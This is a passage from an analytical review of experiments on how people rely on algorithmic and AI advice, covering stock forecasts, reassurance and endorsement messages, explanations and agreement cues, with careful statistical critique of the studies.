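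Half the participants had a good algorithm and half a bad one. Both were the same neural network, but the researchers trained the good version with 15 passes through the data and the bad version with only 2. Participants learned that their algorithm missed by an average of about 4.9% if they had the good version, or 18.4% if they had the bad one.

Everyone did two tasks of ten graphs each, in random order. In both, they first made their own forecasts, then saw the algorithm's and submitted a final answer. In one task they had to choose either their own forecast or the algorithm's (forced choice). In the other they could submit any number (free adjustment).

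The researchers also varied what participants knew about their own ability. A third went straight to the tasks. Another third first made ten practice forecasts and saw their errors, which averaged about 8%. The rest practised and saw the algorithm's practice results next to their own.

The table gives the average weight on advice and the average error of participants' forecasts before and after they saw the algorithm's forecasts. Under forced choice, the weight is the share of the algorithm's forecasts that participants adopted.

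| Practice | Algorithm | Weight, forced choice | Error, forced choice | Weight, free adjustment | Error, free adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Good | 0.624 | 7.6% → 6.1% | 0.515 | 8.7% → 7.3% |
| None | Bad | 0.476 | 8.2% → 10.3% | 0.469 | 8.7% → 10.1% |
| Own results | Good | 0.481 | 6.8% → 6.1% | 0.435 | 8.6% → 7.5% |
| Own results | Bad | 0.198 | 6.6% → 7.8% | 0.171 | 8.2% → 8.7% |
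| Own and algorithm's | Good | 0.552 | 6.5% → 5.8% | 0.482 | 8.2% → 7.3% |
| Own and algorithm's | Bad | 0.277 | 7.1% → 8.0% | 0.168 | 8.6% → 9.1% |

Without practice, people who could adjust freely gave the bad algorithm almost as much weight as the good one, although the bad algorithm's stated error was nearly four times as large. The difference in weight, 0.046, was not statistically significant. Someone who has never forecast a stock price can't easily judge an error of 18.4%, because they don't know whether their own error would be 8% or 30%. These participants rated their own forecasts as slightly less accurate than the bad algorithm's.

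Under free adjustment, practice clearly made people better at telling the good algorithm from the bad one. The weight they put on the bad algorithm fell by 0.30, from 0.469 to 0.171, while the weight on the good one fell by 0.08, which could be chance. The difference between these two falls is more than three times its standard error. Under forced choice, people who had practised had just learned that the good algorithm was better than they were, but they relied on it significantly less than people who had not practised.

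Even after practice, participants gave the bad algorithm too much weight. In all six comparisons involving the bad algorithm, participants' final forecasts were worse than their first ones, and each difference was statistically significant.

The last two rows of the table need some caution because the bad algorithm happened to do much better in the practice round than its stated record. Its practice error was 10.1%, so the participants who watched it saw two conflicting figures. Under forced choice, they adopted more of its forecasts than those who had seen only their own results (0.277 against 0.198). Tse and colleagues call this increase significant, but their appendix gives a p-value of 0.134 after correction for multiple comparisons. The group with the 0.171 weight never saw the algorithm's practice results, so the conflicting figures did not affect it.

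The appendix of Tse and colleagues also shows that the algorithm's errors in the main tasks were 12.4% and 13.4%, lower than the 18.4% participants had read. An algorithm with an actual error of 18.4% would presumably have done more harm if participants had given it the same weights.

### Did control cause the overreliance?

Tse and colleagues describe free adjustment as a condition that reduces algorithm aversion. People who could freely adjust a bad algorithm's output relied on it too much, but the experiment does not show that the freedom to adjust caused the overreliance.

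Among people who had not practised, the weight on the bad algorithm was practically the same whether they had to choose (0.476) or could adjust (0.469). The weight on the good algorithm was lower when they could adjust (0.515) than when they had to choose (0.624). If free adjustment made people discriminate less between the algorithms, it did so by reducing their reliance on the good one.

Even that is uncertain. The gap between the good and bad algorithms was 0.148 under forced choice and 0.046 under free adjustment. These gaps differ by about 0.10, with a standard error of roughly 0.07 if people's weights in the two tasks were unrelated. The gap under free adjustment could also plausibly be anything from −0.06 to 0.15, which just about includes the gap under forced choice. So the lack of a significant difference under free adjustment is weak evidence that people treated the two algorithms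 alike.

Tse and colleagues do not compare the two tasks when testing their hypotheses, because the tasks used different graphs. A more serious problem with comparing them is that both gave people a good deal of control. Even in the stock experiment's forced-choice task, people saw each forecast and could refuse any they disliked. In the 2018 experiments, by contrast, people without control had to commit to the model for all 20 students before seeing any of its forecasts.

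None of these studies compared people with and without control over a bad algorithm, so they don't show whether control increases reliance on one. The stock experiment shows only that people can rely too much on a bad algorithm even when they have control over it.

### Splitting the difference

A simpler explanation for the similar weights is that people who don't know whether to believe their own forecast or the algorithm's choose the midpoint, which gives the algorithm a weight of 0.5 however accurate it is. The weights for people who had not practised were 0.515 and 0.469, neither statistically distinguishable from 0.5.

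Tse and colleagues considered this idea and rejected it. They argued that if people were drawn to the middle, free adjustment should have raised the weight on the bad algorithm above its level under forced choice, and it didn't. But people who can't decide between two forecasts, and have to pick one, will pick the algorithm's about half the time. They would have a weight near 0.5 in both tasks. Tse and colleagues' argument also overlooks the good algorithm, whose weight moved towards 0.5 when people could adjust, as splitting the difference would predict. (It is also a comparison between the two tasks, which they otherwise avoid.)

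An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the forecast, or that some people adopted it and others ignored it. The distribution of individual weights would show which of these happened. After practice, though, people were not following a fixed rule, since they gave the bad algorithm a weight of only 0.17.

Averaging one's own estimate with the algorithm's is often sensible. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions about combining opinions*, point out that when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, their average is more accurate than a typical one of the two. According to *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, choosing the better judge usually beats averaging only when there is enough data to identify that judge. Participants who had never forecast a stock price lacked half of that data because they had no record of their own accuracy.

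### How blending limits the damage

Blending also limits the error that a bad forecast can cause. For one stock, the last price on the graph was 133, the bad algorithm forecast 100, and the actual price 30 days later was 134. A person who adopted the algorithm's forecast would have been 25% too low. A person who expected the price to stay at 133, but moved halfway toward the algorithm's forecast, would have submitted about 117 and been 13% too low.

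In general, for any weight w between 0 and 1,

error after blending ≤ (1 − w) × own error + w × algorithm's error

The blend's error equals the weighted average of the two forecasts' errors when both miss in the same direction, and is smaller when they miss in opposite directions because the errors partly cancel. If w is the weight on the algorithm's forecast, blending can therefore add to the person's own error at most w times the gap between the algorithm's error and theirs.

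In all three groups, relying on the bad algorithm added a smaller share of the possible error under free adjustment than under forced choice, though the comparison is rough because the graphs differed between tasks. Under free adjustment without practice, participants' first forecasts missed by 8.7% and the algorithm's by 13.4%, so adopting all of its forecasts would have added 4.7 points of error. Blending the two added 1.4 points, or 30% of that gap. Under forced choice, the average weight on the algorithm was almost the same, but the added error was 2.1 points out of a possible 4.2, or about half. In the two groups that had practised, forced choice added around 20% of the gap and free adjustment around 10%.

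The forced-choice result also suggests that people who had not practised could not tell which of the bad algorithm's forecasts to avoid. Their final error was 10.3%, and it would have been about 10.2% if they had adopted 47.6% of the forecasts at random. People who had watched the algorithm during practice did a little better than random picking would have, with an error of 8.0% rather than 8.6%.

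Even a weight as small as 0.17 on the bad algorithm did harm, and the published prices suggest that this was because participants and the algorithm tended to be wrong in the same direction. If their errors had been independent, the best weight on these graphs would have been about 0.27, and 0.17 should have helped. But in nine of the ten free-adjustment graphs, the algorithm's forecast and the last price on the graph were both too high or both too low. Typically, a stock that had risen a long way rose a little further, while the algorithm forecast a fall. Many participants presumably started near the last price, so the algorithm's errors would rarely have offset theirs.

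Someone who repeated the last price would have missed by 7.0% on average, less than the participants did. Moving halfway toward the bad algorithm's forecasts would have raised that error to 10.1%, and adopting them fully would have raised it to 13.4%. The best weight for this person to give the algorithm's forecasts is almost exactly zero.

A limit on changes removes most of the protection that blending gives. If people can move a forecast by at most L, their error is at least the algorithm's error minus L. With a limit of 5 points, people could have raised the forecast of 100 only to 105, which is still 22% too low. Tight limits did well in the 2018 experiments because they kept people close to a good model, and they would do the same with a bad model.

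Suppose a school used a model whose forecasts were off by 30 percentiles on average, while its staff's own forecasts were off by 24.5. If staff could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles, those who used it would still be off by at least 28 on average. If that option raised uptake from 47% to 68%, as it did in the 2018 study, about another fifth of the staff would give up their own forecasts for worse ones. Staff who could make unlimited changes could move most of the way back to their own judgement, if they had reason to think the model was poor.

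## Reassuring people about the system in general

Some interventions only add a message about the system as a whole, explaining why it sometimes makes mistakes, that it learns from them, or that other people find it useful. They don't change the algorithm's output or what people can do with it. These messages are cheap, and a company can show the same one beside every recommendation. But because the message is always the same, it doesn't help people tell which recommendations are wrong.

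### What a general message can change

Much like the insurer's banner, a message that makes every recommendation seem sounder by the same amount lowers what signal detection theory calls the threshold for accepting advice. It doesn't help users tell right advice from wrong, and may make them worse at doing so if the reassurance leads them to check less.

A general message can still make reliance more selective between systems, for instance if good systems carry it more often than poor ones. Imagine a hospital group that puts an "approved" notice on 80% of its good systems and 40% of its poor ones. If the notice raises reliance by 10 points wherever it appears, average reliance rises by 8 points on the good systems and 4 on the poor ones. Users would also be right to take some notice of it:

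odds that the system is good, after seeing the message = odds before × (share of good systems with the message ÷ share of poor systems with it)

Someone who thought a system was equally likely to be good or poor should now think it has a two in three chance of being good. If the group put the notice on every system, the ratio would be 1 and users would learn nothing from the notice, though they might well keep responding to it.

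A message can also correct the false belief that any algorithm that makes a mistake must be broken. People who believe this will abandon good and poor systems alike. If they learn that good systems make mistakes too, they have a reason to compare how often each system makes them, and their reliance may recover more on the good system than on the poor one. But this works only if they can see a track record and pay attention to it.

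### Explaining why a system makes mistakes

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) tested a message of this kind in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post, and judged whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. They also saw an automated aid's answer.

The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. This explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

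This is the most direct evidence that reassurance can make people rely more on a system when its accuracy doesn't justify it. It also shows why designers might want to offer such an explanation, since people came to distrust good aids without one. But it does not establish that reliance rose equally on good and poor aids. If an explanation raised reliance by 20 points on a good aid and 5 points on a poor one, it would have increased unwarranted reliance while also making people better at discriminating between the two.

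However, an explanation that excuses errors in general might make people worse at telling good aids from bad ones, because errors are evidence about how good an aid is and the explanation can lead people to ignore that evidence. Suppose a student knows that an aid is right either 90% or 60% of the time, the highest and lowest reliabilities in some earlier soldier-detection studies, and thinks the two equally likely. Over ten slides, the better aid has a 65% chance of making at least one error and the worse aid a 99% chance. A student who gives up on an aid at its first error will therefore usually give up on both.

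The number of errors is much more informative. If the aid gets one slide in ten wrong, the chance that it is the worse aid falls from 50% to about 9%. If it gets four wrong, the chance rises to about 96%:

(0.4 ÷ 0.1)⁴ × (0.6 ÷ 0.9)⁶ ≈ 22, so the odds are about 22 to 1 that it is the worse aid

An explanation helps if it stops the student from overreacting to the aid's first error, but if it also leads them to excuse the fourth, they discount their best evidence that the aid is poor.

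The content of the explanation also matters. Suppose students learn that an aid looks for human shapes, and that a tree's shadow can resemble one. They could then be more careful when the aid reports a soldier on a slide full of shadows, and accept its report on open ground. This explanation describes the system in general but helps people recognize particular errors, which a true but vague statement like "No software is perfect" does not.

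Even if an explanation raised reliance on good and poor systems by the same amount, it could be worthwhile if most systems were good. Let g be the share of good systems among those that carry the message. An equal rise in reliance then pays only if

g ÷ (1 − g) > harm from adopting a poor system's answer ÷ benefit from adopting a good system's answer

Based on the stated errors of the two stock-price algorithms, someone who replaced their own forecast with the good algorithm's would cut their error by about 3.1 percentage points (from 8% to 4.9%), while someone who adopted the bad algorithm's would add about 10.4. A message that increased adoption equally for both would reduce the average error only if at least 77% of the algorithms were good. A company that has tested its systems might meet that condition, but a member of the public choosing among forecasting apps would have little reason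 to assume it holds.

### Telling people that the system learns

In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022, *How to overcome algorithm aversion*) examined the belief that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from their mistakes. Participants saw algorithms that had erred as less capable of learning than humans. When they received evidence that an algorithm could learn, they trusted it more and used it more often.

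For an algorithm that does learn, this corrects a false belief. But people can be right that an algorithm is improving and still be wrong to use it. If the stock-price algorithm's 18.4% error fell by a tenth every month, it would take about eight months to reach the participants' own 8%, and until then anyone who adopted its forecasts would usually do worse than with their own. An algorithm's ability to learn is a good reason to check it again later, but whether to follow it now depends on its current accuracy.

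Reich and colleagues studied whether people would accept an algorithm despite its mistakes. Their studies don't show how evidence that an algorithm is learning affects people's reliance on it when it performs worse than they do. The effect could be harmful, but it could also be small if people who think about an algorithm's progress also notice how much it still needs to improve.

The 2025 experiments on a "learning" label come closer to answering this because they take the accuracy of the advice into account. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five studies in which 1,167 participants had money at stake. The label increased use of the algorithms overall. Above a certain level of accuracy, use also rose more steeply with accuracy for labelled algorithms than for unlabelled ones.

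The label made more difference when the advice was very accurate, which is a sign of selectivity. This may be because people who believe an algorithm is learning see a run of good forecasts as progress, while others attribute it to luck.

The finding is compatible with quite different effects on poor algorithms, though. Here are two invented patterns:

| Accuracy of the advice | Use without the label | Use with the label, pattern A | Use with the label, pattern B |
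|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| At the threshold | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Very good | 50% | 65% | 75% |

In both patterns, use of the labelled algorithm is 25 points higher above the threshold than below it, compared with 10 points for the unlabelled one. The label has no effect on the use of poor algorithms in pattern A, but raises it by 10 points in pattern B. The label is partly selective in pattern B too, but a company that put it on a poor system would still do harm.

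It also matters whether the threshold is above the participants' own accuracy. If it is, the label's extra effect is confined to algorithms that people should use more. Otherwise, some of the extra use goes to algorithms that are less accurate than their users. An increase that grows with accuracy is therefore encouraging, but the label's effect on the use of these less accurate algorithms remains unknown.

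### Telling people that others use it

In *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, Judek (2024) told people what share of others had chosen to use the algorithm. This is close to the endorsement message that Capogrosso and colleagues suggested.

He recruited participants online and told them about two companies in the same industry, A and B, whose share prices had moved closely together. They saw A's price for 30 periods and B's for the first 20, and had to forecast B's price for the last ten. Before forecasting, they chose whether their own ten forecasts or an algorithm's would count towards a bonus of up to $1.67, which depended on accuracy. The algorithm was a simple formula that predicted B's price from A's, and everyone learned that in 6 out of 10 past cases it had come within 10% of the actual price.

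The two groups of 127 people in the final sample differed only in what they read about earlier users. In the group that read that few had chosen the algorithm, 52% chose it themselves, compared with 65% in the group that read that most had. The 13-point difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 25 points.

The algorithm was clearly the better choice. Its forecasts were off by 8.6% on average, compared with 18.5% for people's own forecasts, and earned a bonus of 83 cents rather than 51. If the people persuaded to use it would otherwise have earned 51 cents, the higher uptake was worth about 4 cents per participant. Had the algorithm earned 32 cents less than people's own forecasts, the same increase in uptake would have cost about 4 cents per participant. No condition used an algorithm that forecast worse than the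 participants, so it is unknown how endorsement affects reliance on an inaccurate one.

However, the way Judek obtained the two adoption rates offers a clue. He had asked 29 other people to make the same choice, then split them by their answers to a questionnaire about how much they liked engaging with technology. In the more technology-minded half, 36% had chosen the algorithm, compared with 71% in the other half. Those percentages correspond to 5 and 10 people out of 14.

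Both halves had judged the same algorithm, so the gap between 36% and 71% did not reflect its quality. The main participants still responded to the gap, even though they had read identical accounts of the algorithm's accuracy. A high adoption rate could therefore plausibly lead people to use a poor algorithm too. They might ignore the adoption rate if the stated accuracy were obviously bad, but the stock-price experiment suggests that people who have never tried a task can find it hard to tell whether a given accuracy is bad.

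It is also unclear whether the high adoption rate attracted people or the low one put them off, because every participant saw one or the other. The preliminary survey gives a rough baseline. About 54% of its respondents chose the algorithm, close to the 52% in the low-adoption group, which would suggest that the difference between the groups came mostly from the high rate attracting people. But the survey was so small that the true baseline could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

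Judek found that technology-minded participants used the algorithm less, and suggested that such people may know better when to use technology. Using it less was a mistake in this experiment, but would have looked like good judgement if the algorithm had been poor. Only an experiment with both good and poor algorithms could show whether these people judge algorithms better or are just harder to persuade. Judek also reports that endorsement mainly influenced women. Their use of the algorithm rose by 15 points and men's by 7, but the difference between those increases could easily be due to chance.

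Adoption rates could reinforce themselves if people follow earlier users who were also following others, but the results suggest this effect may be limited. A reported rate of 36% led to 52% adoption, and a reported rate of 71% led to 65%. If the relationship is linear and each new group of users sees the previous group's rate, adoption would settle at about 62% from either starting point. A company that exaggerated its algorithm's popularity would therefore gain users at first, then lose that advantage as real figures replaced the invented one. However, two points are weak evidence of a linear relationship, and this process would be the same whether the algorithm was good or bad.

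Endorsements can be informative when the people giving them have seen results. If nurses have used a warning system for a year, can check its alarms against what happened to the patients, and are free to switch it off, their continued use is some evidence that it works. The number of people who clicked "accept" on their first day is not evidence of this, because they had not yet seen how the system performed.

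An earlier experiment tested an aid whose value was less obvious. In *Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018), people solved mazes after deciding whether to pay for help from an algorithm they knew was imperfect. Some participants received no information about the algorithm, some learned its accuracy, and others read that either 54% or 70% of people had used it. According to Judek, information about other users was the most persuasive, whichever figure people saw.

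That conflicts with his own result, in which the figure mattered. He points out that the maze experiment was small and that it was unclear whether buying the help was the best option. If it wasn't, endorsement may have persuaded people to pay for help that was not worth the price. But the experiment doesn't show whether endorsement would lead people to follow an algorithm that solves mazes worse than they do.

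People may take a description of how a system works as an endorsement of it. Penn State describes a study in which some participants read that their recommendation system used collaborative filtering, which bases suggestions on what other users chose. Others read that theirs used content-based filtering, which matches items to a person's own past choices. The first group was more likely to trust the system, even when it did not deliver the best recommendations, and thought its suggestions were better. These results measure trust rather than reliance, and recommendations are partly a matter of taste. Still, they suggest that mentioning other users can make recommendations seem better, which would make poor ones harder to notice.

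In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), some of the 428 participants saw other people's judgements of a case alongside the AI's prediction for it. These second opinions made participants rely less on the AI, whether its prediction was right or wrong. Information about a particular case can therefore also change how much people rely on an AI regardless of whether its prediction is right. To help people reject only the AI's mistakes, the second opinions would have to contradict it more often when it was wrong, and people would have to notice when they did.

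## Explaining recommendations and showing the system's workings

An explanation usually changes from one recommendation to the next, unlike a reassuring message, so it could help people recognize which recommendations are wrong. Researchers call the methods for producing such explanations "explainable AI". Some methods highlight the features that most influenced an answer, and others give reasons in words or display intermediate results.

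### Evidence or a sign of competence

Schemmer and colleagues describe two ways an explanation can act. First, it can give a person evidence to check. In their example, a child who has only seen big dogs mistakes a very small one for a rat. An AI answers "dog" and highlights the face in the picture. The child sees that the face resembles a dog's and changes their mind. If the AI had answered "cat" and highlighted the same face, the child would have had a reason to doubt the answer.

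People can also take an explanation as a sign that a system is competent, without checking whether the explanation is good.

An explanation can give people evidence about whether a recommendation is right, or it can act as a sign that the system is competent. Both effects make people follow more correct advice, so they differ only when the system is wrong. Evidence should lead people to reject more of the system's mistakes, while a sign of competence should lead them to accept more.

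Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Schemmer and colleagues list five that highlighted the features behind individual predictions. Reliance became more appropriate in two, less appropriate in two, and did not change in the fifth. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, found that explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong advice. It also cites a 2022 meta-analysis, led by Schemmer, in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations brought no improvement over predictions alone.

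### The used-car experiment

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a 2026 used-car experiment that tested both explanations and showing people how the AI judged each type of input. The researchers recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars, but not professionally. Each person looked at 16 real listings, with photographs and specifications such as mileage and registration year, and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers.

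Participants also saw a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers had queried it three times about each car, once with the photographs, once with the specifications and once with both. Everyone saw the verdict based on both. Some people also saw the other two verdicts, some saw a short explanation in words, and some saw all three verdicts with an explanation for each. There were 60 people in each group.

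The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 12 of each person's 16 cars, or 75%. Participants did not learn during the experiment whether their decisions were right.

| Display | Accuracy of final decisions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| Verdict and separate assessments | 63.1% | 72.1% | 36.3% |
| Verdict and explanation | 63.9% | 71.8% | 40.0% |
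| Verdict, separate assessments and explanations | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% |

Decisions were five percentage points more accurate with the richest display than with the plainest. People followed 9.6 points more of the right advice but also 8.3 points more of the wrong advice, almost exactly as they did with the insurer's banner in the invented example. If the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have made decisions worse.

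People were also poor at choosing when to overrule the AI. Across all four groups, they overruled it in 30.5% of decisions and were wrong in about two thirds of those. Even with the richest display, they would have been eight percentage points more accurate if they had accepted every AI verdict.

The experiment can't rule out some improvement in discrimination. The two rises differ by only 1.3 points, but a rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a range of about −9 to 11 points for that difference. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, and the pool of 64 listings contained only 16. Corrective overrides did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = 0.22), so even the fall from 43.8% to 35.4% is uncertain.

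### Separate assessments and explanations compared

Comparing everyone who saw the separate assessments with everyone who did not gives clearer results. The assessments raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.8% to 74.7% and cut the rate of corrective overrides from 41.9% to 35.8%. Both changes were statistically significant, the second narrowly (p = 0.04).

Explanations increased how often people followed correct advice by a similar amount, from 69.9% to 74.6%. Corrective overrides fell only from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52).

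The data are too weak to conclude that explanations are selective and separate assessments are not. Explanations increased acceptance of right advice by 4.7 points and of wrong advice by 2.3, but the margin of error on the difference is roughly 7 points either way. The researchers tested whether the effect of explanations depended on the AI being right and found no sign that it did (p ≈ 0.4).

The effects on overall accuracy are also uncertain. The separate assessments raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which was not significant, and explanations raised it by 2.9 points. Both effects are smaller than the 3.7 points that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting. The researchers count the effect of explanations as significant (p = 0.025) because they had preregistered a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05, on the border of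 significance.

There was also no group without advice, so we don't know how accurate participants would have been on their own. The AI was probably more accurate than they were, in which case following it more helped them on average.

The researchers suggest that neither addition helped people spot errors because both described how the system had reached its verdict and added no evidence about the car. If the AI explains that a price is reasonable because the car has low mileage and good equipment, the explanation sounds just as plausible when the price is €3,000 too high. A buyer who knew what such cars sell for could catch the mistake without the explanation.

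### Agreement as a persuasive cue

Showing separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications had almost all of its effect on cars for which the two assessments agreed. For these cars, it raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered the rate of corrective overrides from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the two assessments were opposite, both rates changed by less than one percentage point.

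The researchers had instead expected people to treat a visible conflict as a warning. They had also set the AI to be right on 75% of the cars in both groups, so agreement did not indicate whether the verdict was right.

Participants didn't know that, and in everyday life agreement usually is informative. Suppose two independent judges are each right 75% of the time on a yes/no question, and either answer is equally likely beforehand. When they agree, the odds that they are right are

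(0.75 ÷ 0.25)² = 9 to 1, or 90%

The photograph and specification assessments were less independent than that, because the same model produced both and could repeat the same error in each. In a 2019 study by Yousif and colleagues, cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation even after reading that only independent support should count.

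The same response to agreement could be mildly useful with a different system. If the AI were right 85% of the time when its assessments agreed and 65% when they conflicted, with half the cars in each group, the changes in behaviour from the experiment would lead people to follow right advice about 5.2 percentage points more often overall and wrong advice about 3.8 points more often. The researchers observed increases of 4.9 and 6.1 points. People would still catch fewer of the errors on which the assessments agreed.

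Tsuchiya and Baba studied agreement among several AIs in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). In their first experiment, 260 people each made 50 predictions about one of three yes/no questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater wanted to meet a partner again. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs with explanations, and answered again. Each AI was a simple decision tree that was right 70% of the time.

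The table shows how often people with a panel of three switched to the majority's answer when it differed from their own.

| Prediction | Switched to right advice, split panel → unanimous panel | Switched to wrong advice, split panel → unanimous panel |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 46% → 90% | 40% → 79% |
| Reoffending | 31% → 54% | 25% → 58% |
| Dating | 37% → 59% | 35% → 68% |

People were far more likely to switch answers when the AI panel was unanimous, and in two of the three tasks, unanimity increased switching more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. People who started with the right answer kept it only 21% to 42% of the time when all three AIs gave the wrong one.

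Still, following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often than split ones. In the reoffending and dating tasks, people's accuracy rose after they saw unanimous advice. Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the AIs agreed, whereas the used-car experiment held the AI's accuracy constant, so it is better evidence that agreement persuades people even when it is uninformative.

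Tsuchiya and Baba also report that a single dissenter eased the pressure to conform. In panels of five, one dissenting AI reduced switching to the majority's answer from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task. But people may just have followed the majority less without choosing better. In the reoffending task, switching to right advice fell from 68% to 35%. The share of right answers that people kept against a wrong majority did not change significantly in any task, and in the reoffending task it fell from 58% to 50%.

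The used-car researchers suggest displaying the separate assessments only when they conflict, so that users aren't shown when they agree. This might work at first, but regular users could learn that no display means the assessments agree.

### Highlighting the features behind an answer

Many explanation methods show which features of a case mattered most to the system. In the hotel-review experiment, Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. This raised switching to right advice much more than switching to wrong advice, but the difference was not large enough to rule out a general rise in switching to the AI's advice, whether right or wrong.

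The accuracy results make selectivity somewhat more likely. The AI was right on only half of the reviews, and participants were right on about 55% before they saw its advice, so switching to its answer more often, regardless of whether it was right, would have slightly reduced their accuracy. Instead, people who saw the highlighted words became 2.5 percentage points more accurate after the advice, while those who saw only the AI's answer became 1.6 points less accurate. The difference between these changes was significant (p = 0.02), but the groups' final accuracies, 56.3% and 53.9%, did not differ significantly.

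The groups also trusted the AI about equally, at 4.40 on a seven-point scale with the highlighted words and 4.45 without them. If the highlighting had worked mainly by making the AI seem competent, trust should have risen.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) also varied the system's accuracy in *The Impact of AI Transparency and Reliability on Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*. Their 54 participants predicted whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 20 decisions with each of three AIs, which were right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and learned the result after every decision.

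One group saw only the AI's prediction. A second also saw charts for the two most important features, such as one showing the share of people at each educational level who earned more than $50,000. A third saw the charts and the AI's confidence in its prediction.

The charts increased compliance with the 60% accurate AI. People accepted more of its correct predictions, with no significant change in how many wrong ones they accepted. Adding the confidence score made no further difference. The charts and the confidence score had no significant effect on compliance with the 75% and 90% accurate systems.

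Within the 60% system, this effect looks selective. The charts may have helped because they contained facts about incomes that people could use in their own judgement. But each group had only about 18 people, and each person saw just eight wrong predictions from that system, so a moderate rise in acceptance of wrong advice could have gone unnoticed. The charts also did not help people reject errors. People who saw both the charts and the confidence score took longer to make corrective overrides than people who saw only the prediction, but did not make more of them.

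The result is less encouraging for choosing between systems. People relied most on the 90% AI regardless of what information they were shown, but extra information increased reliance only on the least accurate system, which narrowed the gap in reliance between it and the better ones. Wang and colleagues say this corrects unwarranted distrust. Whether the distrust was unwarranted depends on how accurate the participants were on their own. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, which included a similar income task, people got about 64% of predictions right across tasks before seeing any advice. If Wang and colleagues' participants were about as accurate, the 60% system was slightly worse than they were.

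A larger experiment found no sign of selectivity. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw how much each feature had contributed to the AI's answer. The AI was 98% accurate in initial testing, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right about only half the cars in the experiment.

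The published correlations imply that people given explanations switched from a right answer to wrong advice an average of about 1.14 times, compared with 0.85 times for people not given them. They switched from a wrong answer to right advice an average of 0.64 times, compared with 0.56. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that explanations caused overreliance.

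Matschak and colleagues base their case on a questionnaire that people answered after the task. Those who found the AI more transparent also tended to think it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people with these opinions switched to wrong advice more often. Once the analysis controlled for these opinions, people who found the AI more transparent switched to wrong advice less often. The researchers conclude that explanations have opposing effects, helping people resist errors but also making them defer to the AI.

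This is plausible, but the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not the opinions. People who had often deferred to the AI may have justified this afterwards by rating it as competent. The paper also stresses that trust and responsibility were significantly associated with more switching to wrong advice but not to right advice. Yet the total association between perceived transparency and switching was practically identical for right advice (0.174) and wrong advice (0.173), which looks more like a general tendency to follow the AI.

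Some displays give people very little they can use to check the algorithm's answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three earlier studies in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Showing them the AI's similarity score did not reduce overreliance in any of the studies. If the AI wrongly judges that two faces match, its similarity score will usually be too high as well.

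### When explanations reduced overreliance

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence that explanations can help people catch errors. They argue that people decide, not always consciously, whether checking an AI is worth the effort. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will skip both and accept the AI's answer.

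A simple version of this idea can be written as a condition. Let p be the AI's accuracy, s the chance that a check leads the person from a wrong answer to the right one, and L what they lose by being wrong. A check is worth the effort if

(1 − p) × s × L > cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes. Participants looked for which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and this path went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

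In the first experiment, 340 people solved mazes of different sizes. The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50. In a large maze, checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is much easier than searching for the exit.

The path also made final answers more accurate in the large mazes. A display that merely made people suspicious would also reduce overreliance, but rejecting the AI's suggestions indiscriminately would have tended to lower accuracy, since the AI was right 80% of the time.

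In the second experiment, another group received the same path as a list of written directions, such as "left, up, right". A wrong path still crossed a wall, but people had to trace the directions through the maze to see it. This group relied on wrong suggestions more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who got no explanation.

The researchers then made the errors obvious by colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to 0%. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate could still be several per cent. But the result suggests that people don't accept an AI's answer once they can see that it is wrong.

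In a fourth experiment, with 114 people, paying 50 cents rather than one cent for a right answer made participants less likely to accept wrong suggestions for the large mazes. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a check that always led to the right exit would be worth an average of 10 cents at the higher rate (0.2 × 50) and 0.2 cents at the lower one.

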